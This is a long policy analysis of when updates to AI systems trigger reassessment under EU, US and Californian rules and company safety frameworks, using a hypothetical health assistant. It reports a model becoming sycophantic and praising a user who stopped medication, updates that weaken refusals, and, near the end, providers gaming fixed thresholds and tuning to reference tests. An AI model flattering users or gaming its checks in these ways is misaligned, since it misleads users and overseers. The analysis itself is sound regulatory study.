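Under Article 25(1), another organisation becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes so. In CERRE's example, a company that uses a general-purpose AI system through an API to filter job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, although it has not altered the underlying technology. The assistant's team is in the same position because it gave general-purpose models a medical purpose.

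If the API company then replaces its model, the duty to reassess most likely stays with the assistant's team. Read literally, Article 25(1) might make the API company the provider of every high-risk system that its update substantially modifies. But this is hard to reconcile with Article 25(4), which treats a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system as a supplier that must help the system's provider.

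The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, sets out more of these companies' duties to each other. When a third party takes over as provider, the original provider must supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. It has none of these duties if it clearly specified that nobody was to change its system into a high-risk one.

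Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The amended text expressly includes suppliers of AI models. It exempts those who publish tools or components, other than general-purpose models, under a free and open-source licence. The maintainers of the assistant's agent library therefore have no duty to the team under this paragraph, but the API provider must sign an agreement. The amendment also makes breaches of both duties punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

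Neither paragraph expressly requires a supplier to announce each update. CERRE finds that the Act contains little on how companies should notify one another of modifications, and it sees no direct duty on a third party to tell the original provider about them. The team should therefore put a notice clause in the written agreement.

### Application dates and older systems

The European Union postponed the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The later date would apply to the assistant if it is a medical device. The duties in Article 25 start on the same dates.

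Under Article 111(2), a system released before the start date that the high-risk rules set for it must follow those rules only if its design changes significantly from that date onwards. It must then meet all of them, including the conformity assessment. According to a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of an EU law) in the amending regulation, if the first unit was released before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

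Under the original Act, a "significant change" in this setting is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. This is awkward to apply because an older system may never have been assessed under the Act, in which case it has no list of foreseen changes to consult. The team's approved baseline would be the best evidence of the system's design on the relevant date.

A supplier's change might also end the exemption. If the team released the assistant in 2027 and the API provider replaced its model in September 2028, the assistant could become subject to the full rules without any decision by its team. The exemption also gives companies a reason to leave old systems alone, even when an update would make them safer.

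The Commission is preparing guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE described them as forthcoming in June 2026, and they do not appear to have been published by early December. The July amendment sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on the overlap between the AI Act and product law, but none for the guidelines on substantial modification. Technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records only one published harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. Until the others are published, providers will have no agreed way to measure compliance when they judge whether a change affects it.

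### Four layers and a replaced model

CERRE proposes that the guidelines sort changes into four layers, which the assistant's team could use as a checklist:

| Layer | Changes that CERRE lists | Possible change to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Fine-tuning, distillation, new types of input, unlearning | The host serves a newly trained version of the open-weight model |
| System | New tools, data sources, agent scaffolds or system prompts | An agent library update lets the model send messages |
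| Safeguards | New filters or guardrails, different safety thresholds | The team loosens the safety classifier to reduce needless refusals |
| Organisation and accountability | Changes in human oversight, monitoring duties or control | The nurse who checks flagged conversations leaves and nobody takes over |

Abraham and Bucknall put safety filters in the same layer as search and routing. CERRE separates them, which is useful because a small change to a filter's threshold can let through a whole class of answers. The organisational layer matters more, because regression tests would not detect staffing changes, such as the nurse leaving.

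A change in any of the layers can be trivial or serious. CERRE suggests asking whether the change adds functions that bring new or greater risks, significantly affects performance, or significantly affects properties such as bias, robustness and interpretability. Much depends on what "significantly" means, so CERRE recommends numerical thresholds where feasible, along with lists of changes that do and do not qualify.

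CERRE's main example is a tool that a retailer buys to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to assess existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance records, and adds analysis of applicants' videos. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate it. Milder changes are harder to classify, such as using the tool for all the retailer's job openings, retraining it periodically on the past year's applications, or lowering the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings page. Even lowering the cut-off can change the tool's risks, although the code and training data stay the same.

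In another version, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer one, and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. CERRE gives no definite answer, because the outcome depends on whether the first assessment anticipated such an update or whether the exemption for continued learning covers it. The exemption looks like a poor fit, since a replaced model has not gone on learning in any ordinary sense. Unless the first assessment specifically planned for the update, the vendor should expect to need a new one, because accuracy is one of the Act's requirements. If the vendor is the tool's provider, this duty falls on the vendor, not the retailer.

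CERRE also wants routine updates to stay outside the regime, so that companies don't avoid improving their systems for fear of new paperwork. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to the project, and such a rule would suit them, though the paper presents its views as the author's own. As a safeguard, the paper suggests that regulators could require a periodic check on whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification.

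### A planned update that harms another system

The Act's test examines one system at a time. CERRE's hospital example shows how a change can pass that test and still cause harm elsewhere. Four AI systems from different vendors handle successive stages of surgery:

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications before the operation.
- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic and is more cautious when A reports a high risk.
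- System C watches for deterioration on the ward. It sets a tighter alarm threshold for patients whom A classed as high-risk, and a looser one for the rest to limit false alarms.
- System D helps to allocate beds, partly on the basis of C's output.

Each system has passed its own conformity assessment. The vendor of System A then recalibrates its model on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor's change control plan covered this update, so the update is probably not a substantial modification of System A.

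But the new scores mean something different from the old ones, and B and C may now receive inputs outside the range on which their vendors validated them. Suppose an elderly patient would have been high-risk under the old scores but is low-risk under the new ones. System C now applies its looser threshold, so her blood pressure has to fall further before a nurse gets an alarm. The new risk estimate may well be more accurate, but C can still perform worse, with no change to its own software, because its vendor chose its thresholds for the old scores.

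CERRE does not say who should respond. The vendor of A has followed its plan, the vendor of C may not know about the update, and the hospital connected the two. CERRE considers the Act's provisions on supplier agreements and monitoring after release particularly relevant here. The monitoring provision, Article 72, requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant, which gives C's vendor some responsibility. But only the hospital is sure to know that all four systems are connected, so it would do well to re-test B and C whenever the distribution of A's risk scores shifts, before relying on the new scores.

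The case is hypothetical, and CERRE has no data on how often such failures occur. Neumann and Singh described the same mechanism for chatbots, but this case is harder because every vendor can show a valid assessment.

### The one-third test for general-purpose models

A company that modifies a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, may also become a provider of that model, whose duties include documenting it and publishing a summary of its training data. The Act doesn't define how much modification is enough, so the Commission issued guidelines in July 2025. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by a law firm, explains that a modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification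 as an indication of such a change.

Suppose the assistant's team fine-tunes an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of medical conversations. A standard estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token:

- Fine-tuning: 6 × 8 billion × 100 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations
- Original training on 15 trillion tokens: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
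- Threshold, one third of the original: 2.4 × 10²³ operations

The threshold is 50,000 times the compute the team used. The number of parameters is the same in both calculations and cancels out, so the team would have to fine-tune on more than 5 trillion tokens to exceed the threshold. Very few companies that adapt a model use close to that many.

If a modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original model's compute, the guidelines set fixed thresholds instead. For most general-purpose models, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, which is still about 7,000 times the compute in the example. For models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models, it is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

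Orrick notes that the guidelines do not say whether a series of smaller modifications should be added together when applying the threshold. The firm advises companies to keep a running total in case they should. The guidelines also do not say who is responsible for a modified model below the threshold. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible, unless the modifier markets the model under its own name. This would be strange for open weights, because the developer might have to answer for thousands of fine-tuned versions it has never seen. Orrick suggests contracts that require licensees to report their modifications, but a developer that adds restrictive terms risks losing the Act's exemptions for open-source models.

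A compute threshold is easy to check and gives small companies some certainty, but it measures danger poorly. A small fine-tune can weaken a model's refusals, and removing a safety filter takes no training. Article 3(23) also applies separately from the threshold, so the team's modest fine-tune could be a substantial modification of the high-risk assistant and require a new conformity assessment, even though the original developer would remain the model's provider.

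### Adding a test of consequences

*The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, proposes catching small but dangerous modifications by combining a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a check for risks that a modification introduces or amplifies. It also borrows an engineering method, failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team lists the ways a product could fail and rates each by its severity, its likelihood and how hard it would be to detect.

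Engineers commonly score severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores. Suppose that fine-tuning on friendly conversations makes the assistant more willing to agree with users who want to exceed a safe dose. The team might rate severity at 9 and difficulty of detection at 6, and raise likelihood from 2 to 4, which would double the product from 108 to 216. Fine-tuning the model on the same number of tokens to improve its spelling would use as much compute but leave the score at 108.

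Two careful teams would agree about the number of tokens but could disagree about whether the likelihood was 3 or 5. If the compute part of the test stays near one third, almost every disputed case will depend on these judgements. Unless regulators ask for the test results behind the scores, companies that want to avoid new duties will choose low scores.

One of Hacker and Holweg's own examples supports judging changes by their consequences. In it, a model that assists with industrial maintenance retrieves an outdated document and gives advice that endangers workers. Document retrieval ranks low on their scale of customisation because it leaves the model unchanged, and a test based on training compute would miss the danger for the same reason.

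They also recommend that companies keep the unmodified model and run the same tests on both versions. If only the modified version gives the harmful answer, the modification is probably responsible. Identifying the cause matters for compensation as well as regulation. Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who substantially modifies a general-purpose model becomes a "manufacturer" under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive and may have to pay for harm caused by defects. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

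### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in more detail how a company can get changes approved in advance. Its August 2025 guidance covers predetermined change control plans for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to market the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new submission.

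A plan has three parts. The first describes each proposed modification. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, including the criteria the new version must meet. The third, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of the modifications, individually and together.

The manufacturer of a ward alarm like System C might plan to retrain it once a year to reduce false alarms, provided that it still detects at least 90% of deteriorating patients. A retrained version that detected 88% would fail the protocol, so the manufacturer could not release it under the plan. Changes outside a plan follow the usual rules, which for many devices require a new submission if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in intended use.

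These rules cover a supplier's changes because the manufacturer is responsible for the whole device, including software it bought. The supplier makes no submission to the FDA. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to obtain, where applicable, a written agreement that suppliers will notify them before changing a purchased product.

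Under such a plan, the manufacturer has to finish the protocol before a new model reaches patients. The plan is therefore only practical if the manufacturer controls when the change happens, which rules out using aliases.

### California's rule for frontier models

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a total that includes the developer's later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report.

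The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a modification is big enough to need a new report. Each developer can therefore set its own threshold, though the public can read it and compare it with what the developer does.

The assistant's team has no duty under SB 53 when its API provider updates a model. It may benefit from the report, but the absence of one does not show that the update is safe. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of events such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. An update that made the model worse at recognising dangerous drug combinations could harm many users, one at a time, without coming close to meeting that definition.

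### Software updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, such as phone apps and connected devices. It also uses the term "substantial modification", and CERRE notes that its definition has the same structure as the AI Act's, covering changes that affect compliance or alter the intended purpose. According to a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), a site that publishes EU legislation, a software update is substantial if it changes the purpose in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, or if it changes the nature of the hazard or raises the level of cybersecurity risk.

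The Commission has published guidance on this test, but has not yet done so for the AI Act. The guidance, announced on 27 July 2026 in the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, contains 67 practical examples and is not legally binding. According to CERRE, the Commission told companies in the March draft to examine whether an update introduces new routes of attack, enables new attack scenarios, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. These questions would transfer well to AI. For instance, if an agent library gains the ability to open web pages, strangers can place instructions where the model will read them.

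Security fixes are not automatically exempt from reassessment. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance* reports that the final text includes an amended paragraph on this point. A security update can be a substantial modification if it introduces risks that the original assessment did not foresee, or takes the product beyond its intended purpose. A changelog entry that calls an update a "patch" is therefore not enough to rule out reassessment.

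Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act Commission issues first draft guidance* explains that the Act treats a substantially modified product as newly placed on the market, and whoever made or commissioned the change becomes the product's manufacturer. If the assistant's team ships an app with a new version of the agent library, the team has changed the product, even though volunteers elsewhere wrote the code. The Act's main obligations apply from 11 December 2027, and its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. The Act does not cover products that fall under the EU's medical device rules, so the team would face this test only if its assistant is not a medical device.

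### One change under five rules

Suppose the API provider replaces the model behind the name that the assistant requests, and the assistant's answers about medicines become less accurate. The rules assign the responsibility differently:

| Rule | Does the replacement count? | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, unless the first assessment properly planned for it | The assistant's team carries out a new conformity assessment |
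| Commission's one-third test | No, because the test concerns modifications by downstream companies | The API provider keeps its existing duties for its own model |
| FDA device rules | Yes, if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and no authorised plan covers it | The device manufacturer makes a new submission |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if the replacement is a new or substantially modified frontier model | The model's developer publishes a report |
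| Cyber Resilience Act | Often not, because the Act covers remote processing only where the manufacturer designed it or is responsible for its design | The product's manufacturer, if the replacement does count |

The AI Act and the FDA make the company that released the finished product responsible for reassessing it. This is reasonable because that company knows how people use the product, but it may be the last to learn of the change. If the team had offered the assistant only as a source of general medical information, these rules would probably not require it to reassess anything after the same replacement, even if users received the same wrong doses.

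## Re-review conditions that organisations set for themselves

Where the law doesn't require a new assessment, whether anyone reviews a changed system depends on the organisation's own conditions. Developers of the most capable models have published detailed conditions, partly because the EU and California expect written safety frameworks from them. These frameworks deal with catastrophic risks and have little bearing on errors such as wrong doses of medicine. The assistant's team should still read them, because they set out when the developer of its hosted model will reassess it, and because the team can copy their structure.

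### Light evaluations and full assessments

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* dates from July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. The safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Signatories must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

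Measure 1.2 of the Code has two levels of assessment. At the lighter level, a company runs quick, often automated evaluations at trigger points it has chosen in advance. It can define these by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computing power spent on each answer, or "affordances", which include the tools a model can use. The company must describe and justify its trigger points in its safety framework. Light evaluations don't have to meet the Code's quality standards for full ones, so a company can run them often.

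In a full assessment, the company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. It must do this before release and again whenever the conditions in Measure 7.6 arise, though it can reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. Bad results from a light evaluation can also lead to a full assessment.

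### Grounds for a new full assessment

By the time it releases a model, a signatory gives the Commission's AI Office a Model Report, which explains why the company considers the risks acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, it must update the report and repeat the full assessment when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. The Code lists five examples:

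- A condition that the company itself named has come true. Every Model Report must state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further post-training, additional tools or more computing power per answer.
- The model's use, or the way developers build it into systems, has changed materially.
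- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate, or evaluation methods have materially improved.

The first example would be the easiest for the assistant's team to adopt, because the approved baseline already lists the assumptions behind the approval. The last two can apply even when nobody has changed the model. A near miss at a rival company is enough to trigger a re-review if the rival's model is similar.

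If a signatory deliberately changes its model in a way that triggers an update, it must finish the new assessment before making the change available. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time", which the Code doesn't define. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed.

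Abraham and Bucknall say that governance rules mostly cover the model layer. This is true of the one-third compute test but less true of Measure 7.6, which covers new tools and integrations that do not change the weights. The Code's definition of a model also includes versions with different tools or safeguards, so a provider that loosened a filter might need a new full assessment.

Their complaint about undefined terms is harder to answer, because the Code sets no numerical threshold for "materially". The closest substitute is the set of measurable risk tiers that each company must define, at least one of which must lie above what the model can currently do. A change that lifts the model into a higher tier is plainly material. For smaller changes, the company must use its own judgement. It can satisfy the Code by giving responsibility for monitoring how it manages risk to an executive who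 doesn't also run research or products. It must also give the AI Office any updated report within five business days.

The assistant's team may never see these reports, because signatories publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The team has some influence because it can report serious incidents, and signatories must make such reporting easier for downstream developers. If a signatory learns that its model's involvement led to serious harm to someone's health, it must tell the AI Office within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone died. An incident is also one of the grounds in Measure 7.6, so a well-documented report from a customer could lead the signatory to start a new assessment.

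### A template for company rules

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, has turned the Code into sample text for a developer, called *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). METR warns that it doesn't consider the draft state of the art or believe that the draft reduces risks to acceptable levels. The draft is still useful because its triggers are more concrete than the Code's.

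A company using the template would run light evaluations each time a model's effective compute doubles. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods. Between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, the company would run them three times. The company would also evaluate the model after each phase of post-training, when it showed new capabilities on benchmarks, and before giving it new tools, opening it to more teams or using it to run significant internal operations.

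The compute trigger matters less after release, because an update usually takes far less computing power than the original training, and a new system prompt takes none. The post-training trigger is more useful. Under this template, DeepSeek's July update to V4-Flash would have required at least a light evaluation, because the company had redone the post-training. The template lists its trigger points under development, but it also cites Commission guidelines that treat later development from the same pre-training run as part of one model's lifecycle, even after release.

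METR's template calls for a full assessment after material changes to the model's capabilities, tendencies, affordances or "configurations", or to the assumptions behind the decision to accept its risks. A change to how the provider routes requests could count as a configuration change. METR has left a placeholder for the company to justify its trigger points. Filling it in may be the hardest part, because the company would have to argue that a model can't become dangerous between one trigger point and the next.

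An August 2025 draft by METR gives a possible example of a measurable risk tier. A model enters the tier for cyberattacks when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. An update that raised a model from five-hour challenges to seven-hour ones would leave it below the tier, but a careful company would still treat the update as material because the Code requires a safety margin for errors in testing.

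METR also gives criteria for when a company can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk, and so use lighter evaluations and simpler reports. A model qualifies if the company foresees no materially different risk scenario, the model scores no higher than an already assessed model on quick capability benchmarks, and the company knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

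This shortcut can miss harmful changes in behaviour, because capability benchmarks don't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests or flatters its users. An update that weakened refusals but left capabilities unchanged would pass the benchmark condition, and it would fail the last condition only if somebody had already noticed the weaker refusals. The assistant's team, or any other downstream team that wants a shortcut for minor updates, should therefore include its regression set among the quick tests.

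### Anthropic's and OpenAI's conditions

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, relies mainly on scheduled reviews. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than any model covered by its published risk analyses. If it determines that a model used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

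The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If the company's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The current policy uses the word "significantly" without defining it. Anthropic explains that AI is developing too fast for it to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. It concedes that this flexibility is a problem because developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

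Anthropic's commitments are weaker for changes outside the weights. It undertakes either to maintain the safeguards described in a Risk Report or to track and report noteworthy changes to them, generally in a later Risk Report. It also promises "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. It could therefore loosen a classifier and explain the change up to six months later. Under the Code, it would have to complete a full assessment before making the change if the change materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. Anthropic says it addresses stricter legal requirements in separate documents, so the voluntary policy doesn't show everything the company must do.

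The condition for analyses between reports also depends only on capability, so an update that made a Claude model more willing to answer harmful questions, but no more capable, wouldn't meet it.

Outsiders have limited ways to check Anthropic's judgements. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy institute GovAI, calls the Risk Reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk were right. The policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report's substance only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers models that can automate AI research and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk.

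OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company tracks new capabilities that could cause severe harm. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, applies parts of that approach to the EU Code and California's law. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) describes the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach.

According to Blockport's short news summary, *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI considers at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. By the same account, it must revise a report if post-training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk, so a change outside the model's weights can require a revision.

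A six-month interval is too long to catch most updates. The three changes to `chat-latest` between May and August would all fit within one interval. Whether any of them led to a revised report would depend on the other condition, which relies on OpenAI's judgement of its own updates. The assistant's team can't assume that a new version under the same name comes with a new safety assessment.

### Conditions for organisations that use other companies' models

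General standards for organisations that use AI mention third parties but do not specify exactly which changes should trigger a new review. NIST's *Manage* recommends regular monitoring of risks from third-party resources, including pre-trained models. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires new risk assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed or occur. Neither document sets a numerical threshold, so two organisations could follow the same standard and respond differently to the same update.

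*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) finds a similar gap in the US military's rules for buying software. The study tests the rules and related guidance, such as a White House budget office memo on buying AI, against hypothetical purchases. For a hypothetical targeting system, it rates the instructions on monitoring and updates after delivery as direct and actionable. But it rates the rules for this stage as only partial overall, because they lack clear triggers for detecting drift, retraining a model or authorising it again.

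Updates raise another problem when a government agency uses a model to make decisions about people. US agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule and take public comments before they adopt it. If an update makes a model that screens benefit claims reject more of them, the agency is applying a stricter rule in practice, even though the written rule hasn't changed.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes a special procedure for material model changes, defined as updates that significantly affect outcomes, reasoning or affected populations. The procedure would be lighter than full rulemaking but would give more notice than a silent update. The paper argues that requiring full rulemaking for every minor adjustment would freeze the use of AI, while requiring no process would let agencies avoid the procedures that make their actions legitimate.

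Mentioning affected populations is useful because totals can hide a shift between groups. If a model rejects 100 claims from each of two groups of 500 people, and after an update rejects 60 from one and 140 from the other, the total is still 200. A trigger based on the overall rejection rate would miss the change. The assistant's team could compare results by age group or language for the same reason.

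A downstream team can model its own list on one from robotics. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists updated software dependencies, changed cloud services, new tools, new users and newly discovered hazards among the changes that can invalidate a safety claim. It recommends an impact analysis for every safety-relevant change to find out which claims, assumptions and tests the change affects. A minor change may need only targeted regression tests, but one that affects the robot's body, physical authority, exposure to hazards or core behaviour may require a new evaluation of the whole system.

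The physical authority category extends easily to software, such as a tool that orders medicines. The paper also warns against deploying an update just because it improves average benchmark performance. A newer model could answer more medical questions correctly overall and still do worse on those about overdoses.

### Triggers based on the type of update

*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* proposes using the type of update to decide how closely to examine it. This post on the OECD's AI policy site is based on research by the Future Society, a think tank. It presents the authors' views, not the OECD's. The researchers examined 143 changelogs that Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI published between October 2023 and January 2025, and sorted the updates into eight types.

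The authors judged that about 61% of the updates could increase systemic risk because they added features, improved capabilities or made a model more widely available. Under 5% focused on improving safety or security. The authors propose a comprehensive risk assessment for updates that expand capabilities, introduce features or bring a model to new platforms. Minor performance improvements and updates to developer tools would get a simplified assessment or none, and regulators would encourage safety improvements.

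The proposal would put most updates in its heaviest category, although it is meant to be proportional. If each changelog represents one update, 61% of the 143 changelogs would mean about 87 comprehensive assessments in 16 months, or roughly one a month for each of the five companies. One example in this category is the launch of the Gemini app on iPhones. A new app can reach more people, including children, but that does not seem to justify always testing it as much as a new model.

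The paper's opening example also shows that an update's label can mislead. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model became sycophantic. The model told one user who had stopped taking medication that it was proud of them. OpenAI had meant the update to improve the model's personality, so a reviewer sorting updates by type might well have called it a minor improvement and given it a simplified assessment or none.

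The paper acknowledges that regulators would need to define and measure changes correctly, so that updates don't "sneak in significant capability jumps" without review. It recommends clear thresholds, standard documentation and monitoring of behaviour over time. Of these, monitoring would have helped most with GPT-4o, provided that it measured sycophancy.

### Triggers based on measured effects

Abraham and Bucknall rely more on measurements. Their scheme, outlined earlier, matches the provider's duty to the evidence of change. In detail, its three triggers are:

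- **Capability trigger (full re-evaluation):** A change moves benchmark scores beyond a set threshold, significantly alters refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or introduces a dangerous capability that the model lacked before.
- **Drift trigger (updated documentation):** The model's answers to a large set of prompts shift beyond a calibrated threshold. One possible sign is that the model less often follows a required output format.
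- **Component trigger (log entry within a fixed period):** The provider modifies the system prompt, classifiers, search, routing, tools, computing budget or tokeniser.

One update can activate all three. If the API provider behind the health assistant replaced its safety classifier, it would have to log the new component. If tests then showed that the system refused far fewer harmful requests, the provider would also have to do a full re-evaluation. The name "capability trigger" is a little misleading here, because the model may not have gained any new ability.

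The component trigger is the easiest to apply because the provider knows when it has replaced a classifier and doesn't have to decide whether the change was material. A log entry alone gives customers little protection, but they can use it to know when to run their own tests. Abraham and Bucknall do not specify the length of the reporting period. Even a week would be a long time for the assistant's team if the new classifier had started to let dangerous answers through.

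Their proposal applies most directly to hosted models, where one company controls what users get. They leave open-weight models for future work, since anyone who downloads one can modify it substantially. The assistant's host could keep a log, but the scheme would not cover the classifier that the team downloaded.

### Repeating the measurements after every change

*A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (Nemteanu, Mancebo and colleagues, 2025) takes a stricter approach. It advises small companies that develop medical AI to treat any modification to a model, or to a system of models, as a new iteration, so they don't have to decide which changes matter. For each iteration, the company repeats the measurements it chose at the start, such as accuracy for each group of patients, but doesn't have to repeat the rest of the ethical review. The paper argues that even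 minor updates can bring back old biases or change how well a model works for particular groups.

The rule is clearer than one based on material changes, but elsewhere in the paper Nemteanu and colleagues recommend a new assessment after any "material change", which brings back the judgement that the stricter rule was supposed to remove. The stricter rule also works only for changes that the company knows about. To detect a silent update to a hosted model, the team would need the detectors and scheduled tests from its baseline.

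The four kinds of update below show how differently the three proposals would work in practice:

| Change by the API provider | *Proportional oversight* | Abraham and Bucknall | Nemteanu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds web search | Comprehensive assessment | Log entry, and more if tests show a large enough shift | Repeat the original measurements |
| Retrains the model to sound friendlier | Simplified assessment or none, if it counts as a minor improvement | Depends on the measured shift | Repeat the original measurements |
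| Tightens a biology filter | Encouraged as a safety improvement | Log entry, and full re-evaluation if refusals change significantly | Repeat the original measurements |
| Launches a phone app with the same model and settings | Comprehensive assessment | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |

A provider concerned with catastrophic risk would see the filter as an improvement, but if it blocked ordinary health questions, the assistant's team could consider the fault serious enough to delay the change.

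### The cost of frequent testing

Providers can object that strict triggers would slow down updates, including useful ones. Abraham and Bucknall expect this resistance and accept that fixed thresholds would raise compliance costs, expose companies to more audits and remove some of the freedom that silent updates now give them. They reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes. They claim only that such rules can coexist with fast-moving technology, not that AI carries the same risks. The comparison shows that change control is possible, but it is imperfect because aircraft makers don't usually replace a major component every few weeks.

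*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) answers the cost objection better by treating an evaluation as a chain of links between test results and a claim about real use. An update reopens only the links whose object, conditions or assumptions it changes. When the hosted model changes materially, the assistant's team needs new evidence about its answers, but it can often keep the test questions, reference answers and scoring procedure. The paper recommends more re-testing where the stakes are high or the supplier discloses little about the change. It also accepts that some models may change too often for a particular use to be practical. A team in that position can't keep relying on evidence about the old model.

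Automated re-testing of a language model is cheap. At the GPT-4.1 prices used in the comparison of detection methods, one run of 400 prompts would cost about 15 cents, or more if the answers are long. Human review costs more. If a clinician spends two minutes on each of 50 answers, every update takes an hour and forty minutes of their time.

Nemteanu and colleagues argue that such tests needn't disrupt a company's work if it schedules them from the start. That is plausible for updates the company makes itself, but a supplier's update can arrive at any time. The researchers developed their framework with a small medical AI company and planned to record the hours each phase took in a pilot. Their paper reports no results from the pilot, so the claim that small companies can manage the process remains untested.

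### Gaming the thresholds

Any fixed threshold gives a provider an incentive to stay just below it. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that providers may optimise for the reference tests while their models drift in other ways. They suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders access to private tests, which they say would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. They also want legal protection for people who test models in good faith, because some providers' terms restrict benchmarking.

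The way a threshold is written can make it easier to game. Suppose a rule requires a full re-evaluation when the refusal rate on harmful requests falls by five percentage points. The update in the earlier example, which raised the number of harmful answers from 8 to 20 out of 400, wouldn't trigger one because the rate fell by only three points. A second update that lowered the rate by another three points, to 92%, would raise the number of harmful answers to 32, four times the original. That update wouldn't trigger a re-evaluation either if the provider compared each version only with the one before it.

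The assistant's team would catch the second drop by comparing each version with its approved baseline. It could also count harmful answers instead of relying on the refusal rate, and require a re-review whenever the count doubles. That threshold would still be a judgement, but the team would have chosen it before knowing which update it wanted to install.

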